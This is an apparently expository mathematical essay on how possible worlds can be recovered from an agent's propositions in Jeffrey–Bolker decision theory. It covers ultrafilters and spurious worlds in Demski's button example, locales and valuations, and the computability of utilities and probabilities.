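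How much this spurious world matters depends on the agent. Suppose E and "never" each have probability 0.5, each Fₙ has positive probability and desirability 10, and "never" has desirability −10.

- If the probabilities of the Fₙ add up to 0.5, nothing is left for the spurious world. It has probability zero, and we can give it any utility.
- If they add up to only 0.3, the spurious world has probability 0.2. If E has desirability 10, then v(E) = 5, of which the days account for 3. The spurious world accounts for the other 2, so its utility is 2/0.2 = 10.
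- With the same probabilities, E might have desirability 4. Then v(E) = 2, the days still account for 3, and the spurious world has utility −1/0.2 = −5.

The last agent values a first press on any particular day at 10, but a press on some day or other at only 4. Jeffrey's rule allows this because it covers only finite combinations. No utility function defined just on the days and "never" can reproduce these desirabilities, because an average of tens is ten. *On additive property of finitely additive measures* (Kunisada, 2019) shows that, on the original set of points, a finitely additive measure provides densities for all suitable v only if it has a property partway between finite and countable additivity. The probabilities that add up to 0.3 lack this property. Moving to the Stone space restores the density, here by adding a world.

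The example also shows why the desirabilities must be bounded. Let the probabilities of the Fₙ add up to 0.5, but let v(E) be 6 instead of 5. The extra 1 has to belong to the spurious world, which has probability zero. A press after day n then becomes more desirable without limit as n grows, although a press on any particular day is still worth 10. There is no density, because a finite utility on a set of probability zero adds nothing to an average. Kunisada distinguishes the condition that v(A) is zero whenever P(A) is zero, which holds here, from the stronger requirement that v(A) is small whenever P(A) is small enough. Only the stronger requirement carries over to the Stone space.

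Bolker's continuity axiom rules out both the missing probability and the extra value. If P is countably additive and A is the infinite "or" of exclusive propositions A₁, A₂, …, the ultrafilters that contain A but none of the Aᵢ have total probability P(A) − P(A₁) − P(A₂) − … = 0. Propositions then correspond to sets of worlds, if we ignore differences of probability zero. *Uniform logical proofs for Riesz representation theorem, Daniell-Stone theorem and Stone's representation* (2019) gives a new proof of the representation theorem for algebras of this kind.

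### Demski's invalid description

Demski came across the same spurious world in another form. A commenter had asked what it means for the universe of endless zeros to be infinite, and Demski granted that a different way of describing worlds could give this universe a short description. His example puts an extra digit in front of the string of days, 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does, so that a program can work out the utility from the first digit. But this language also contains the description 1000…, a 1 followed by endless zeros, which Demski called invalid because it corresponds to no world. He challenged the commenter to find a language that made the example computable, covered every world and contained no invalid descriptions.

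The invalid description is the spurious ultrafilter. Its first digit makes E true, and its zeros make the proposition for each day false. If we admit it as a world and assign it a utility of 10, the button utility becomes continuous. In the original language, the strings 1000…, 0100…, 0010… are each worth 10, but they converge to the string of zeros, which is worth −10. With the extra digit, they become 11000…, 10100…, 10010… and converge to the spurious world 1000…, which is also worth 10. The world in which the agent never presses the button is now 0000…, which differs from all the others in its first digit.

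When the spurious world has probability zero, we can give it this value. For the agent that values it at −5, there is still a jump, but it is now between days worth 10 and the world they converge to, which is worth −5.

Compactness also limits how far Demski's challenge can be met. Suppose that every infinite string of digits describes a genuine world, and that finitely many digits are always enough to tell on which day the agent first presses the button, or that it never does. The strings would then fall into infinitely many separate regions, each identifiable from finitely many digits, which is impossible in a compact space. Declaring 1000… to be another description of pressing the button on day 1 would technically meet the challenge, but someone reading the digits of that string could never confirm that the agent had pressed on day 1. A language that settles "ever" and every particular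 day in finitely many steps therefore has to include 1000… as a spurious world.

### Two completions of an algebra

A participant in the same discussion suggested another way to get worlds from an algebra without atoms, by adding the missing infinite "or"s and taking the atoms of the resulting complete algebra. On this proposal, the atoms for the algebra of infinitely many yes/no questions would be the infinite strings of answers. That is true of a different construction, but not of what mathematicians ordinarily call the completion.

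The ordinary completion of an atomless algebra is also atomless. Every new proposition in the completion is an "or" of old ones, so every possible new proposition has a possible old one that implies it. That old proposition splits into two possible parts because the old algebra has no atoms, so the new one splits as well. A single infinite string of answers doesn't appear in the completion, because no possible proposition about finitely many answers implies that string.

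The *canonical extension* consists of all sets of ultrafilters, including sets that contain only one. Its atoms are exactly the ultrafilters. The two constructions give different results for the algebras discussed so far:

| Algebra | Atoms of the ordinary completion | Atoms of the canonical extension |
|---|---|---|
| Button (Fₙ and E) | Each day, and "never" | Each day, "never", and "on no day" |
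| Infinitely many yes/no questions | None | Every infinite string of answers |
| Bolker's algebra | None | Ultrafilters, each with probability zero |

The ordinary completion preserves the infinite "or"s that the algebra already has. In the button example, E remains the "or" of all the days, and only sensible worlds appear. The canonical extension makes the "or" of all the days a new proposition, stronger than E, and in the spurious world E is true but this new proposition is false. Neither construction is always better, because the ordinary completion can leave an agent with no worlds at all, while the canonical extension always provides worlds but may include some that make no sense.

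### Worlds from cautious preferences

Worlds can also come out of an agent's preferences without any probabilities. Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, consider an agent that ranks descriptions, such as the wording of a contract or a bill. It can combine descriptions with "and" and "or", but they need not have negations. It may make sense to think about all apples, for example, but not about all non-apples. The agent can compare any two descriptions, its comparisons are transitive, and they obey two axioms:

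1. A more specific description is at least as good as a less specific one.
2. If the agent strictly prefers both A and A′ to B, it strictly prefers "A or A′" to B.

These axioms suit a negotiator who expects the other side to exploit every ambiguity, so more precise wording can only help. Piermont and Pivato prove that a ranking of propositions obeys them exactly when a worst-case rule can produce it from a set of ranked outcomes. Under this rule, the agent considers proposition A at least as good as proposition B when every outcome that fits A is at least as good as some outcome that fits B.

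In their construction, the outcomes are *prime filters*. A prime filter is a consistent set of descriptions that contains everything its members imply. It must also contain at least one of A and B whenever it contains "A or B". If every description has a negation, prime filters are the same as ultrafilters.

The main step of the proof finds a sufficiently bad outcome. Suppose the agent considers A at least as good as B. By the axioms, the set of descriptions it strictly prefers to A is closed under making a description more specific and under joining two descriptions with "or". B is not in this set, so the same principle that provides ultrafilters for Stone's theorem provides a prime filter that contains B and nothing from the set. This filter is an outcome in which B is true and no true description is better than A.

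This agent is not a Jeffrey–Bolker agent. If it prefers A to B, the axioms make "A or B" exactly as bad as B, whereas averaging puts it strictly between A and B. The theorem shows that recovering worlds from propositions doesn't depend on averaging. But it leaves a similar indeterminacy about single worlds. If the algebra is atomless and all worlds are equally good, making one world better changes no description's worst case, because every description that fits that world also fits others. Piermont and Pivato give a formula that picks out one ranking of outcomes from the ranking of descriptions, but other rankings of outcomes would explain the same preferences.

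### Worlds from preferences over programs

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) derives expected utility instead of a worst-case rule. The agent chooses between simple programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM; otherwise buy 100 shares of Google". Programs are built from primitive choices and tests. A primitive test is a yes/no question, and other tests are combinations of primitive ones. The atoms of the agent's language are the 2ⁿ possible ways to answer all n primitive tests.

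The main axiom, *cancellation*, compares two lists of programs. If the two lists lead to the same primitive choices at every atom, each the same number of times, then the agent can't prefer every program in one list to its counterpart in the other. For instance, "if t then a else b" and "if t then b else a" together lead to one a and one b whether or not t is true, and so do the choices a and b. So if the agent finds "if t then a else b" at least as good as a, it must find b at least as good as "if t then b else a".

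Blume and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy a version of this axiom exactly when there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent them as expected utility. If the agent can compare all its options, the states can be the atoms, which are the ultrafilters of a finite algebra. If it can't, there may be too few atoms. For example, an agent with no tests has a language with only one atom, but if it can't decide between two choices, representing its indecision with a single utility function takes at least two states. In general, a state has to specify both an atom and a way of completing the agent's preferences, as if the agent were uncertain about what it wants.

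The representation needs more states if outcomes are sums of money fixed in advance. Suppose an agent again has no tests, and ranks 100 Google shares between $50,000 and nothing. With a single state, the shares would have to be equivalent to one of those two sums. The representation needs one state in which Google is a good investment and another in which it is a bad one, although the agent cannot express that distinction. These worlds are more detailed than the agent's own propositions. They belong to the theorist's model, and the theorist has a lot of freedom in choosing them. Even the probabilities may not be unique. If the agent prefers a to b, and prefers "if t then a else b" to "if t then b else a", any probability of t above one half fits those preferences.

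The same framework can produce impossible worlds. Blume and colleagues discuss a 1982 experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the figures gave the number of patients who survived, 18 per cent preferred radiation, but 44 per cent did when equivalent figures gave the number who died. If "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" are separate primitive tests, then some atoms make one true and the other false. A more sophisticated agent can remove these atoms by adopting an axiom that the two tests are equivalent. No axiom in the button algebra removes the press on no day. Such an axiom would have to be true whichever day the button is pressed, and also if it is never pressed. Only the trivial proposition is true in all those cases, and the spurious ultrafilter contains it too.

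## Algebras of propositions that have no worlds at all

A world where the button is pressed, but on no day, is possible only because an ultrafilter need not respect infinite "or"s. We could also require that whenever an infinite "or" is true in a world, at least one of the propositions it joins is true. This requirement removes only the spurious world from the button example, but it removes every world from Bolker's atomless algebra.

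### Verifiable propositions

The stricter requirement comes from point-free topology, where we start with open regions and only afterwards ask whether there are any points. In ordinary topology, we start with a set of points and choose some of its subsets to be the open regions.

We can think of an open region as a proposition that a finite amount of observation can verify. Leinster (2011), in *On the Law of Large Numbers (Such As 60)*, gives the example of someone watching an endless series of coin tosses. At any time, she has seen only finitely many of them. She can verify "at least one toss comes up heads" if it is true, because she will eventually see a head. She can never verify "every toss comes up tails", although a single head would refute it.

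If A and B are verifiable, so is "A and B", because an agent can verify one and then the other. An "or" of infinitely many verifiable propositions is also verifiable, since verifying one of them is enough. An infinite "and" may not be, because verifying it could take an infinite amount of work, according to the entry *locale* in nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia.

A *frame* is a collection of propositions that contains the "or" of any collection of its members and the "and" of any finite number of them. "A, and at least one of B₁, B₂, …" must also be the same proposition as "at least one of 'A and B₁', 'A and B₂', …". A *locale* is a space described only by its frame. The propositions need not be sets of anything or have negations that obey classical logic.

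*The point of pointless topology* (Johnstone, 1983) traces the idea to Stone's theorem, which showed that algebra alone could produce interesting spaces. In the late 1950s, Charles Ehresmann and his student Jean Bénabou went further and studied frames as spaces whether or not they came from points. Johnstone recalls an unimpressed reviewer who described one paper as being about "valueless measures on pointless spaces".

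A *point* of a locale is a choice of which propositions in its frame are true. The set of true propositions must contain the trivial proposition but not the impossible one, everything its members imply, and the "and" of any two members. Whenever it contains an "or", finite or infinite, it must contain at least one of the propositions that the "or" joins. For coin tosses, the points are exactly the infinite strings of heads and tails.

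Some frames have no points. The nLab entry describes a locale of infinite lists that contain every real number. Its basic propositions have the form "the nth entry is x", and its laws require each place to have exactly one entry and each real number to appear somewhere. A point would be a list of all the real numbers, and Cantor proved that no such list exists, so the locale has no points. It still has many different propositions that are neither trivial nor impossible.

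### Why points are atoms

A complete Boolean algebra is a frame in which every proposition has a classical negation. Lehner (2025) proves in *Measure theory via locales* that the points of such an algebra correspond exactly to its atoms.

For the set of all propositions that an atom a implies, the only condition that needs checking is the one about infinite "or"s. If a implies the "or" of B₁, B₂, …, then a is the "or" of "a and B₁", "a and B₂", and so on. At least one of these, say "a and Bₙ", must be possible. Since no proposition splits a, "a and Bₙ" is a itself, so a implies Bₙ.

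Now take any point, and let x be the "and" of all its members. The point contains "x or not x", so it contains either x or "not x". The proposition "not x" is the "or" of the negations of all the members. If the point contained "not x", it would also contain the negation of one of its own members, and therefore the impossible proposition. So it contains x, and x is possible. For any proposition B, the point contains either B or its negation, and x implies whichever it contains. No proposition can therefore split x, so x is an atom.

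*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes a world as a maximally specific event. In a complete Boolean algebra, this description is correct for worlds that respect infinite "or"s. Bolker's algebra has no maximally specific events, so it has no such worlds.

### The interval without its numbers

*On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory* (Rute, 2018) identifies an infinite "or" that any point would violate. Suppose the earlier algebra of regions of the unit interval, which ignores differences of length zero, had a point, and let probability be length. Cut the interval into halves, then quarters, then eighths, and so on. At each stage, the point contains exactly one of the pieces. Let Uₖ be the proposition that the number lies outside the chosen piece at stage k. Its probability is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the "or" of U₁, U₂, U₃, …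 has probability 1 and is the trivial proposition. The point must contain this "or", and therefore some Uₖ, which contradicts its containing the piece that Uₖ rules out.

The algebra still has ultrafilters, because an ultrafilter can exclude every proposition in an infinite set and still contain their "or". For example, some ultrafilters contain "below 1/2", "below 1/4", "below 1/8" and so on. They exclude "above 1/2", "above 1/4", "above 1/8" and so on, but they contain the "or" of these, which is the trivial proposition because it leaves out only the number 0. Every ultrafilter of a complete atomless algebra has this defect. The "or" of all the propositions it excludes is the trivial proposition, since otherwise some possible proposition would imply every member of the ultrafilter and would therefore be an atom.

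These ultrafilters can't be identified with the numbers in the interval, because more than one can lie at the same number. Divide the interval into bands from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4 and so on, and let D be the proposition that the number lies in an odd-numbered band. For every k, both D and its negation are compatible with the proposition that the number is below 1/2ᵏ. There are therefore at least two ultrafilters at zero, one containing D and the other containing its negation.

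An algebra of propositions does not determine which worlds underlie it, even if we assume that some do. A defender of worlds may object that we started with the numbers and threw them away, so the worlds exist but the agent's propositions are too coarse to identify them. The same objection can be made for every algebra with a suitable probability, because Lehner proves that each of them comes from some space of points when we ignore sets of measure zero. But more than one space will do. Leinster explains that infinite strings of coin tosses are equivalent to numbers in the interval for the purposes of measure theory, since we can read each string as binary digits. Yet 0.1000… and 0.0111… are two strings and one number. Someone who believes in underlying worlds has to decide whether these are two worlds or one, and the agent's beliefs and desirabilities have no bearing on the answer.

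Set theorists can also supply points by enlarging the mathematical universe. Rute describes Solovay forcing, in which the larger universe contains sequences that belong to every set of probability one from the smaller universe. These sequences behave like points of the smaller universe's algebra. But the larger universe has its own algebra of regions, which has no points by the same proof.

### Utility as a map from numbers to propositions

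The utility density can also be defined without worlds, but it has to take a different form. In the discussion of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Alex Mennen objected that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory does not relate to ordinary utility theory as point-free topology relates to ordinary topology. The theory's V assigns numbers to propositions, whereas Mennen suggested that a point-free utility function should assign propositions to sets of numbers.

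This reversal is standard in point-free topology. An ordinary utility function on worlds assigns to every set S of numbers a proposition, "the utility is in S". That assignment still makes sense without worlds, as long as it respects finite "and" and infinite "or". Lehner defines random variables this way. Rute notes that for real-valued random variables, the definition gives exactly the usual measurable functions, if we count functions that differ only on a set of probability zero as the same.

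We can derive Mennen's kind of function from V. For each number r, let G(r) be the largest proposition whose possible parts all have desirability above r. G(r) is then the proposition "utility exceeds r".

The largest one, G(r), is the disjunction of all the propositions that have the property. Because every possible proposition has positive probability, countably many of them are enough to form this disjunction, and we can trim them so that they do not overlap. Any possible part of G(r) then divides into exclusive pieces that each have desirability above r. Its desirability is a weighted average of theirs, so it is also above r.

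Suppose each number x in the unit interval has utility x, so that the stretch from a to b has desirability (a + b)/2. G(0.5) is then the stretch from 0.5 to 1, which is where x exceeds 0.5. Every possible part of that stretch has desirability above 0.5, and any larger region would include a part that doesn't. The stretch from 0.2 to 1 has desirability 0.6, but it isn't part of G(0.5) because the part from 0.2 to 0.3 has desirability only 0.25.

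No proposition outside G(r) has desirability above r. Suppose some proposition B outside G(r) did, and we remove from B as many exclusive parts with desirability r or less as possible. These parts can't make up all of B, because B's desirability would then be at most r. Every possible part of what remains has desirability above r, so the remainder belongs to G(r), which contradicts the assumption that B lies outside G(r).

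For r < s, "G(r) and not G(s)" is thus the proposition that utility is above r and at most s. We can recover the desirabilities from these propositions and their probabilities. Within the range from 0.2 to 0.5, utility is equally likely to lie between 0.2 and 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.4, or between 0.4 and 0.5. The lower limits average 0.3 and the upper limits average 0.4, so the desirability of "G(0.2) and not G(0.5)" is between 0.3 and 0.4. Narrower bands bring both averages as close as we like to 0.35, which is therefore the desirability.

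Mennen was therefore right that V is not a point-free utility function. V is closer to a point-free expected utility, but it determines a point-free utility function. Unlike the conversion to worlds in the Stone space, deriving this function does not require bounded desirabilities, because Bolker's continuity axiom makes v countably additive.

It also leaves nothing arbitrary. The utility density on the Stone space was free to vary on a set of worlds with probability zero, but here such a set corresponds to the impossible proposition. In the earlier coin example, "every toss comes up tails" becomes impossible once we ignore differences of probability zero, so we don't assign it a utility. Rute points out the same feature in the work of the Russian mathematician Šanin, who in the 1960s defined integrable functions without reference to points, so that f(0) = 1 has no meaning for such a function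 f.

The propositions G(r) depend less on the agent's beliefs than V does. Suppose the agent comes to expect higher numbers without ruling anything out, while very narrow stretches keep nearly the same desirabilities. The desirability of the stretch from 0.2 to 0.5 might rise from 0.35 to 0.4, but G(0.5) would still be the stretch from 0.5 to 1. These propositions thus serve the same purpose as utilities on atoms in a finite algebra.

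We can also find these propositions without numbers by replacing "has desirability above r" with "is better than X", where X is some proposition in the agent's ranking. In the earlier example, where region A is better than B and B is better than C, the possible propositions we get are A and "A or B". Bolker's transformations change the utilities of the regions but not these propositions. If the agent also ranked propositions by likelihood, the utilities would be fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Villegas proved in 1964 that if a likelihood ranking satisfies four basic axioms and a continuity axiom, and there are no atoms, exactly one probability measure represents it (stated in Mackenzie 2025, *Subjective inference*).

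### Valuations and random sequences

Bolker's algebra contains the negation of every proposition, including many that no one could verify. To assign probabilities only to verifiable propositions, mathematicians use *valuations*. A valuation μ gives the impossible proposition 0 and never gives a proposition more than anything it implies. It also satisfies

μ(A) + μ(B) = μ(A or B) + μ(A and B).

This replaces the rule for adding the probabilities of exclusive propositions, because without negations we may be unable to divide "A or B" into exclusive parts. For example, the stretches from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.3 to 0.8 each have length 0.5. Together they cover 0.8 and overlap by 0.2, so both pairs of lengths sum to 1. In a *continuous* valuation, as propositions grow ever weaker, their probabilities must also approach the probability of their infinite "or".

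Measuring only open regions loses little information. Goubault-Larrecq (2018) notes in *The locale of random elements of a space* that for a large class of spaces, including the interval and the space of coin-toss sequences, each finite continuous valuation corresponds to exactly one ordinary measure. Vickers (2011) constructs, in *A monad of valuation locales*, a locale whose points are the valuations on a given locale. So even if a set of propositions has no worlds, the possible states of belief about them can be the points of a space.

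The best-known use of valuations to build a space without points is the computer scientist Alex Simpson's locale of random sequences. No sequence of coin tosses satisfies every law that holds with probability 1, though Simpson explains in *The locale of random sequences* that this would be a natural definition of randomness. The reason, given in *Generalized spaces for constructive algebra* (2020), is that for any sequence α, the proposition "the tosses differ from α somewhere" is verifiable and has probability 1, but is false of α itself. Most theories of randomness therefore restrict the laws that a random sequence has to satisfy, whereas Simpson keeps all the laws and accepts a space that has no individual sequences as points.

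His construction treats two verifiable propositions as the same if they differ only with probability zero. Goubault-Larrecq does this by replacing each open region with the largest open region that differs from it by probability zero. On the interval, "below 0.5 or above 0.5" becomes the whole interval. The points of the resulting locale are the outcomes that have positive probability on their own, so the locale for an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has no points.

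Simpson's locale and Bolker's algebra contain different propositions, which affects what an agent can value. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed, and the nth one enclosed in an interval of length at most 1/4ⁿ. Let U be the proposition that the number lies in at least one of these intervals. U is verifiable, and its probability is at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. But every stretch between 0 and 1 contains a fraction, so no verifiable proposition that could be true rules U out. In Bolker's algebra, "not U" is an ordinary proposition with a probability of at least 2/3, so the agent can assign it a desirability, whereas Simpson's locale has no open region corresponding to "not U".

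The law of large numbers raises a similar issue. It implies that the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1, so in the algebra of all measurable propositions, "the proportion of heads approaches one half" is trivially true. Leinster reports that Simpson said in a talk that the law does not hold for the whole locale of random sequences, because any finite series of tosses is compatible with any long-run proportion, and so observation can never verify or refute the law. According to Leinster, Simpson did show that the law is consistent with everything observable. Rute compares the locale to Kurtz randomness, a weak standard that a sequence can meet even if its proportion of heads doesn't approach one half. Simpson's locale therefore has too few propositions for an agent that cares about long-run averages.

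### Overlaps that contain no points

Two propositions, like two regions of space, can also be compatible even though no point lies in both. The Banach–Tarski theorem states that we can divide a ball into five pieces, move them around and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The usual response is that some of the pieces have no defined volume. Lehner describes another response. Simpson and Olivier Leroy independently extended volume to all *sublocales*, the point-free parts of space, which include one for every set of points. The five pieces have no points in common, but the corresponding sublocales overlap, so there is no reason to expect their volumes to add up to the ball's volume.

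Lehner extends the result from volume to a much wider class of measures. In *Formalization of caratheodory extension on Locales*, Christian K (2025) announced that a team had checked several of Leroy's results, including strict additivity, in the proof assistant Lean. *Lebesgue integration on σ-locales* (2024) addresses integration, which any theory of expected utility requires. It uses σ-locales, which need only countable "or"s, and aims to define integrals for arbitrary real-valued functions, not just measurable ones.

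The more useful part of Lehner for decision theory is the definition of a *probability system*, a complete Boolean algebra with a probability that respects infinite "or"s and is zero only for the impossible proposition. Bolker's axioms give an agent a probability system with no atoms. Lehner starts from basic events with known probabilities and builds the rest of the algebra from them. A growing family of events counts as adding up to a larger event when their probabilities approach that of the larger event. Here again, the points of the result are the points of the original space that individually have positive probability.

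An agent can therefore have some worlds, but too few to account for all its probability. Suppose it gives probability 0.3 to the number being exactly 0.5 and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over the interval. "Exactly 0.5" is now an atom with a determinate utility, but the rest of the algebra has no atoms. An average over worlds would cover only 30 per cent of the agent's probability, while Jeffrey's rule covers all of it.

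### Which algebras carry a probability

A complete, atomless algebra must meet two further conditions to have a suitable probability, meaning one that is countably additive and positive on every possible proposition.

First, the algebra must be *measurable* in Lehner's sense: for every possible proposition, some finite measure that respects infinite "or"s gives it a positive value. Second, every collection of mutually exclusive possible propositions must be countable. At most n exclusive propositions can have a probability of 1/n or more, so a single probability can be positive on only countably many of them. The algebra of all sets of real numbers meets the first condition but not the second, because the sets containing a single number are mutually exclusive and there are uncountably many of them. When both conditions hold, we can divide the trivial proposition into countably many parts,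 each with a measure that is positive on every possible proposition within that part. We can then scale these measures to totals of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and add them to get a suitable probability, rescaling the sum to 1 if there are only finitely many parts.

The *regular open sets* of the interval meet the second condition but not the first. A regular open set is an open region without cracks. Everything in the interval except 0.5, for example, is open but not regular, because the missing point is a crack. To join regions with "or", we combine them and fill in the cracks. The negation of a region is the largest open region outside it. These rules give a complete Boolean algebra. It has no atoms, because any stretch divides into two shorter ones. It also has no uncountable collection of exclusive propositions, because exclusive regions each contain a different fraction and there are only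 countably many fractions.

Suppose this algebra had a countably additive probability. Ever shorter stretches around a fraction have only that fraction in common, and a single number is not an open region, so their "and" is impossible and their probabilities shrink to zero. We can therefore choose a stretch around the nth fraction with probability at most 1/4ⁿ. The "or" of all these stretches then has probability at most 1/3. But the stretches reach into every part of the interval, so once we fill in the cracks, their "or" is the trivial proposition, which has probability 1. This is a contradiction, so the algebra has no countably additive probability, not even one that gives some possible propositions probability zero.

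The stretches in this proof resemble the ones that made up U. If we ignore differences of length zero, U has a probability of at most 1/3 and its negation is possible. If we ignore cracks, U is certain. Both algebras treat single numbers as negligible, but only the first allows the probabilities that Bolker's theorem produces. So no agent who strictly prefers one regular open set to another can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms.

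An agent can still satisfy Jeffrey's rule on this algebra. We can list the stretches whose endpoints are fractions, choose an ultrafilter containing each one, and give these ultrafilters weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The probability of a region is the total weight of the ultrafilters that contain it. Every possible region contains one of the listed stretches, so it has positive probability. If we also give each ultrafilter a utility between fixed limits, the desirability of a possible region is the weighted average utility of the ultrafilters that contain it, and these desirabilities obey Jeffrey's rule. However, the probabilities are only finitely additive, and the desirabilities come from ultrafilters that contain some infinite "or"s without containing any of their parts. So on this algebra, an agent can obey Jeffrey's rule only with the kind of probability that Bolker's continuity axiom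 excludes.

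## Worlds that exist but cannot be computed or constructed

Bolker's atomless algebra has no worlds that respect infinite "or"s. The theorem behind Stone duality implies that it does have ultrafilters, but the theorem relies on an axiom of set theory that guarantees they exist without providing an example of one. Even where we can describe worlds, there may be no program that produces one or computes its utility. Mathematicians who accept only constructive proofs would also object to some steps in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, which involves comparing real numbers and dividing by them.

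### Ultrafilters and the axiom of choice

The *Boolean prime ideal theorem* states that every possible proposition in a Boolean algebra belongs to some ultrafilter. The usual proof relies on the axiom of choice, under which every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. The theorem is weaker than the axiom of choice, but it doesn't follow from the other standard axioms of set theory.

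If we can list the propositions, we don't need the theorem. We start by accepting any possible proposition, then go down the list. We accept each proposition if it is consistent with everything accepted so far, and accept its negation otherwise. The list determines every step, so there is nothing to choose. An agent that expresses its propositions as sentences in a finite alphabet can list them.

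Bolker's algebra is too large to list, and for regions of the unit interval we can show that the existence of an ultrafilter depends on some form of choice. Any ultrafilter on these regions contains one half of the interval, one quarter within that half, and so on, and these pieces shrink towards a single number x. The ultrafilter also contains either "above x" or "below x". If it contains "above x", we can divide the region above x into numbered bands that get narrower as they approach x. The sets S of natural numbers for which the ultrafilter contains "the number lies in a band whose label is in S" then form an ultrafilter on the sets of natural numbers, and none of them is finite. But set theorists have built models of set theory without choice in which no such ultrafilter exists, so in these models the algebra of regions has no ultrafilters.

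Jeffrey's rule refers only to propositions, so it still works in these models. Most mathematicians use the axiom of choice without worrying about it, and its absence wouldn't change any of the agent's decisions. Still, it would be odd to explain an agent's values by its attitudes to worlds that nobody can describe and that exist only if we adopt that axiom.

### Why a computable utility is continuous

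Suppose again that each world is an infinite history, written as a string of digits, one for each day. A program that computes a history's utility to within some margin reads only finitely many of its digits. If it reads only the first k, it prints the same number for every history that begins with those digits, so the utilities of any two such histories differ by at most twice the margin. The utility is therefore *continuous*, meaning that for any margin, some finite initial part of a history determines its utility to within that margin.

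The button utility fails this test, as *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* explains. After reading k zeros, a program can't distinguish the history of endless zeros, worth −10, from the one in which the agent first presses the button on day k + 1, worth 10. The St Petersburg game, whose payoff doubles with every toss before the first head, fails for the same reason, since after any number of tails the payoff could still be arbitrarily large.

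Discounting later presses would remove the problem. If a first press on day t were worth 20/2ᵗ − 10, it would be worth 0 on day 1, −5 on day 2 and −7.5 on day 3. After k zeros, the utility could be at most 20/2ᵏ⁺¹ above −10, so a program could stop once this gap was small enough. Without discounting, we could instead let the program revise its answer. It would print −10 at the start and replace it with 10 if it ever read a 1. Its last answer would always be right, but as long as it had read only zeros, nobody could know whether −10 was final.

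A utility function can be continuous but uncomputable. For example, a function that gives every history the same utility is continuous, but no program can compute it if that utility is an uncomputable number.

### The value of the button

An agent may be able to compute its expected utility even when it can't compute the utility of each history. Take the earlier probabilities for Demski's example: 1/2 for never pressing the button and 2^−(t+1) for first pressing it on day t. After n days without a press, the probability that it will still press the button has shrunk from 1/2 to 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, while "never" keeps its original 1/2. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives

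P(never, given no press for n days) = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1),

V(no press for n days) = 10 · (1 − 2ⁿ) / (1 + 2ⁿ).

The value of the agent's prospects is 0 at the start. If no press occurs, it falls to −3.33 after one day, −7.78 after three days and about −9.98 after ten. These calculations are easy because the agent knows exactly how much probability remains for later presses.

Vanessa Kosoy, in the review posted with *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, gives an example in which this knowledge is missing. Coin tosses at the beginning of time select a random computer program, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The probability of a press on any given day is computable. In n steps the computer can read at most n tosses, so we can run all 2ⁿ cases for n steps and count those that halt at step n. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button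 is the probability that a random program halts. This number, Chaitin's constant Ω, is uncomputable. The value of the agent's prospects, 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, is therefore also uncomputable.

Adding up the days gives better and better lower bounds on Ω, but no program can determine how far they are from Ω. An agent choosing between pressing now and following the random program doesn't need to know this distance. Pressing now is worth 10, and following the program is worth less because some programs never halt. But suppose the alternative is a sure 3. The lower bounds will eventually show that following the program is worth more than 3 if it is, but they will never settle the question if it is worth less.

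The agent could make its values computable by giving up countable additivity. It could keep the probabilities for individual days and give "ever pressed" some computable probability between Ω and 1. The excess over Ω would belong to the spurious world, where "ever pressed" is true but the agent presses the button on no day. Bolker's continuity axiom rules this out, so with these probabilities for individual days, the agent can't both satisfy Bolker's axioms and have a computable value for its prospects.

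Kosoy asks how often an uncomputable utility has computable expectations, and doubts that we need such utilities. I think the example shows that Demski's case for uncomputable utilities is weaker than it first appears. Moving from worlds to propositions helps only if the agent can also bound the probability of everything that might happen after it stops calculating.

### From a computable probability to a computable world

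Computable probabilities always lead to at least one computable world. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves this for probabilities on infinite sequences of answers. The result applies to any algebra if a program can list its propositions and compute the probability of each finite combination of them.

We answer the questions one at a time, always following a branch whose probability we have verified to be positive. Suppose we know the answers so far have a joint probability of at least 0.2. The next question divides this between two branches, so at least one branch has a probability of 0.1 or more. We compute both probabilities to within 0.02. At least one result will be 0.08 or more, so the true probability of that branch is at least 0.06. We follow that branch and repeat with a smaller margin of error. Every step ends after finitely many calculations,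 and every finite part of the list of answers has positive probability. The answers therefore never contradict each other, and together they settle every proposition.

The resulting world may not be sensible. In Demski's example, "ever pressed, but not in the first n days" has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is positive for every n. The procedure can therefore make "ever pressed" true and "pressed on day n" false for every n, which gives the spurious world. The procedure also doesn't determine the utility of the world it finds, since that world may have probability zero.

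Computable worlds can also be very unrepresentative. Rute describes Kreisel and Lacombe's 1957 result that a program can list open intervals that contain every computable number between 0 and 1 and have a total length as small as we like. Suppose the total length is below 0.01 and the agent spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 1. If it gets 10 when the number lies in one of these intervals and 0 otherwise, every computable world is worth 10, but the agent's expected value is less than 0.1.

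The exact probability that the number lies in one of these intervals must be uncomputable. If we could compute it, we could also compute how much of each part of the unit interval lies outside them. We could then keep narrowing to a smaller part with positive probability outside the intervals, and so compute a number that none of them contains.

### The sentences of arithmetic

An agent that reasons about computer programs needs propositions about what they will do. *Peano arithmetic*, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, can express these propositions and prove the output of any program that halts. A probability on its sentences is *coherent* if it gives every theorem probability 1 and if the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever the axioms prove that A and B are incompatible. If such a probability were computable, the procedure above would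 yield a computable world, here a complete and consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic.

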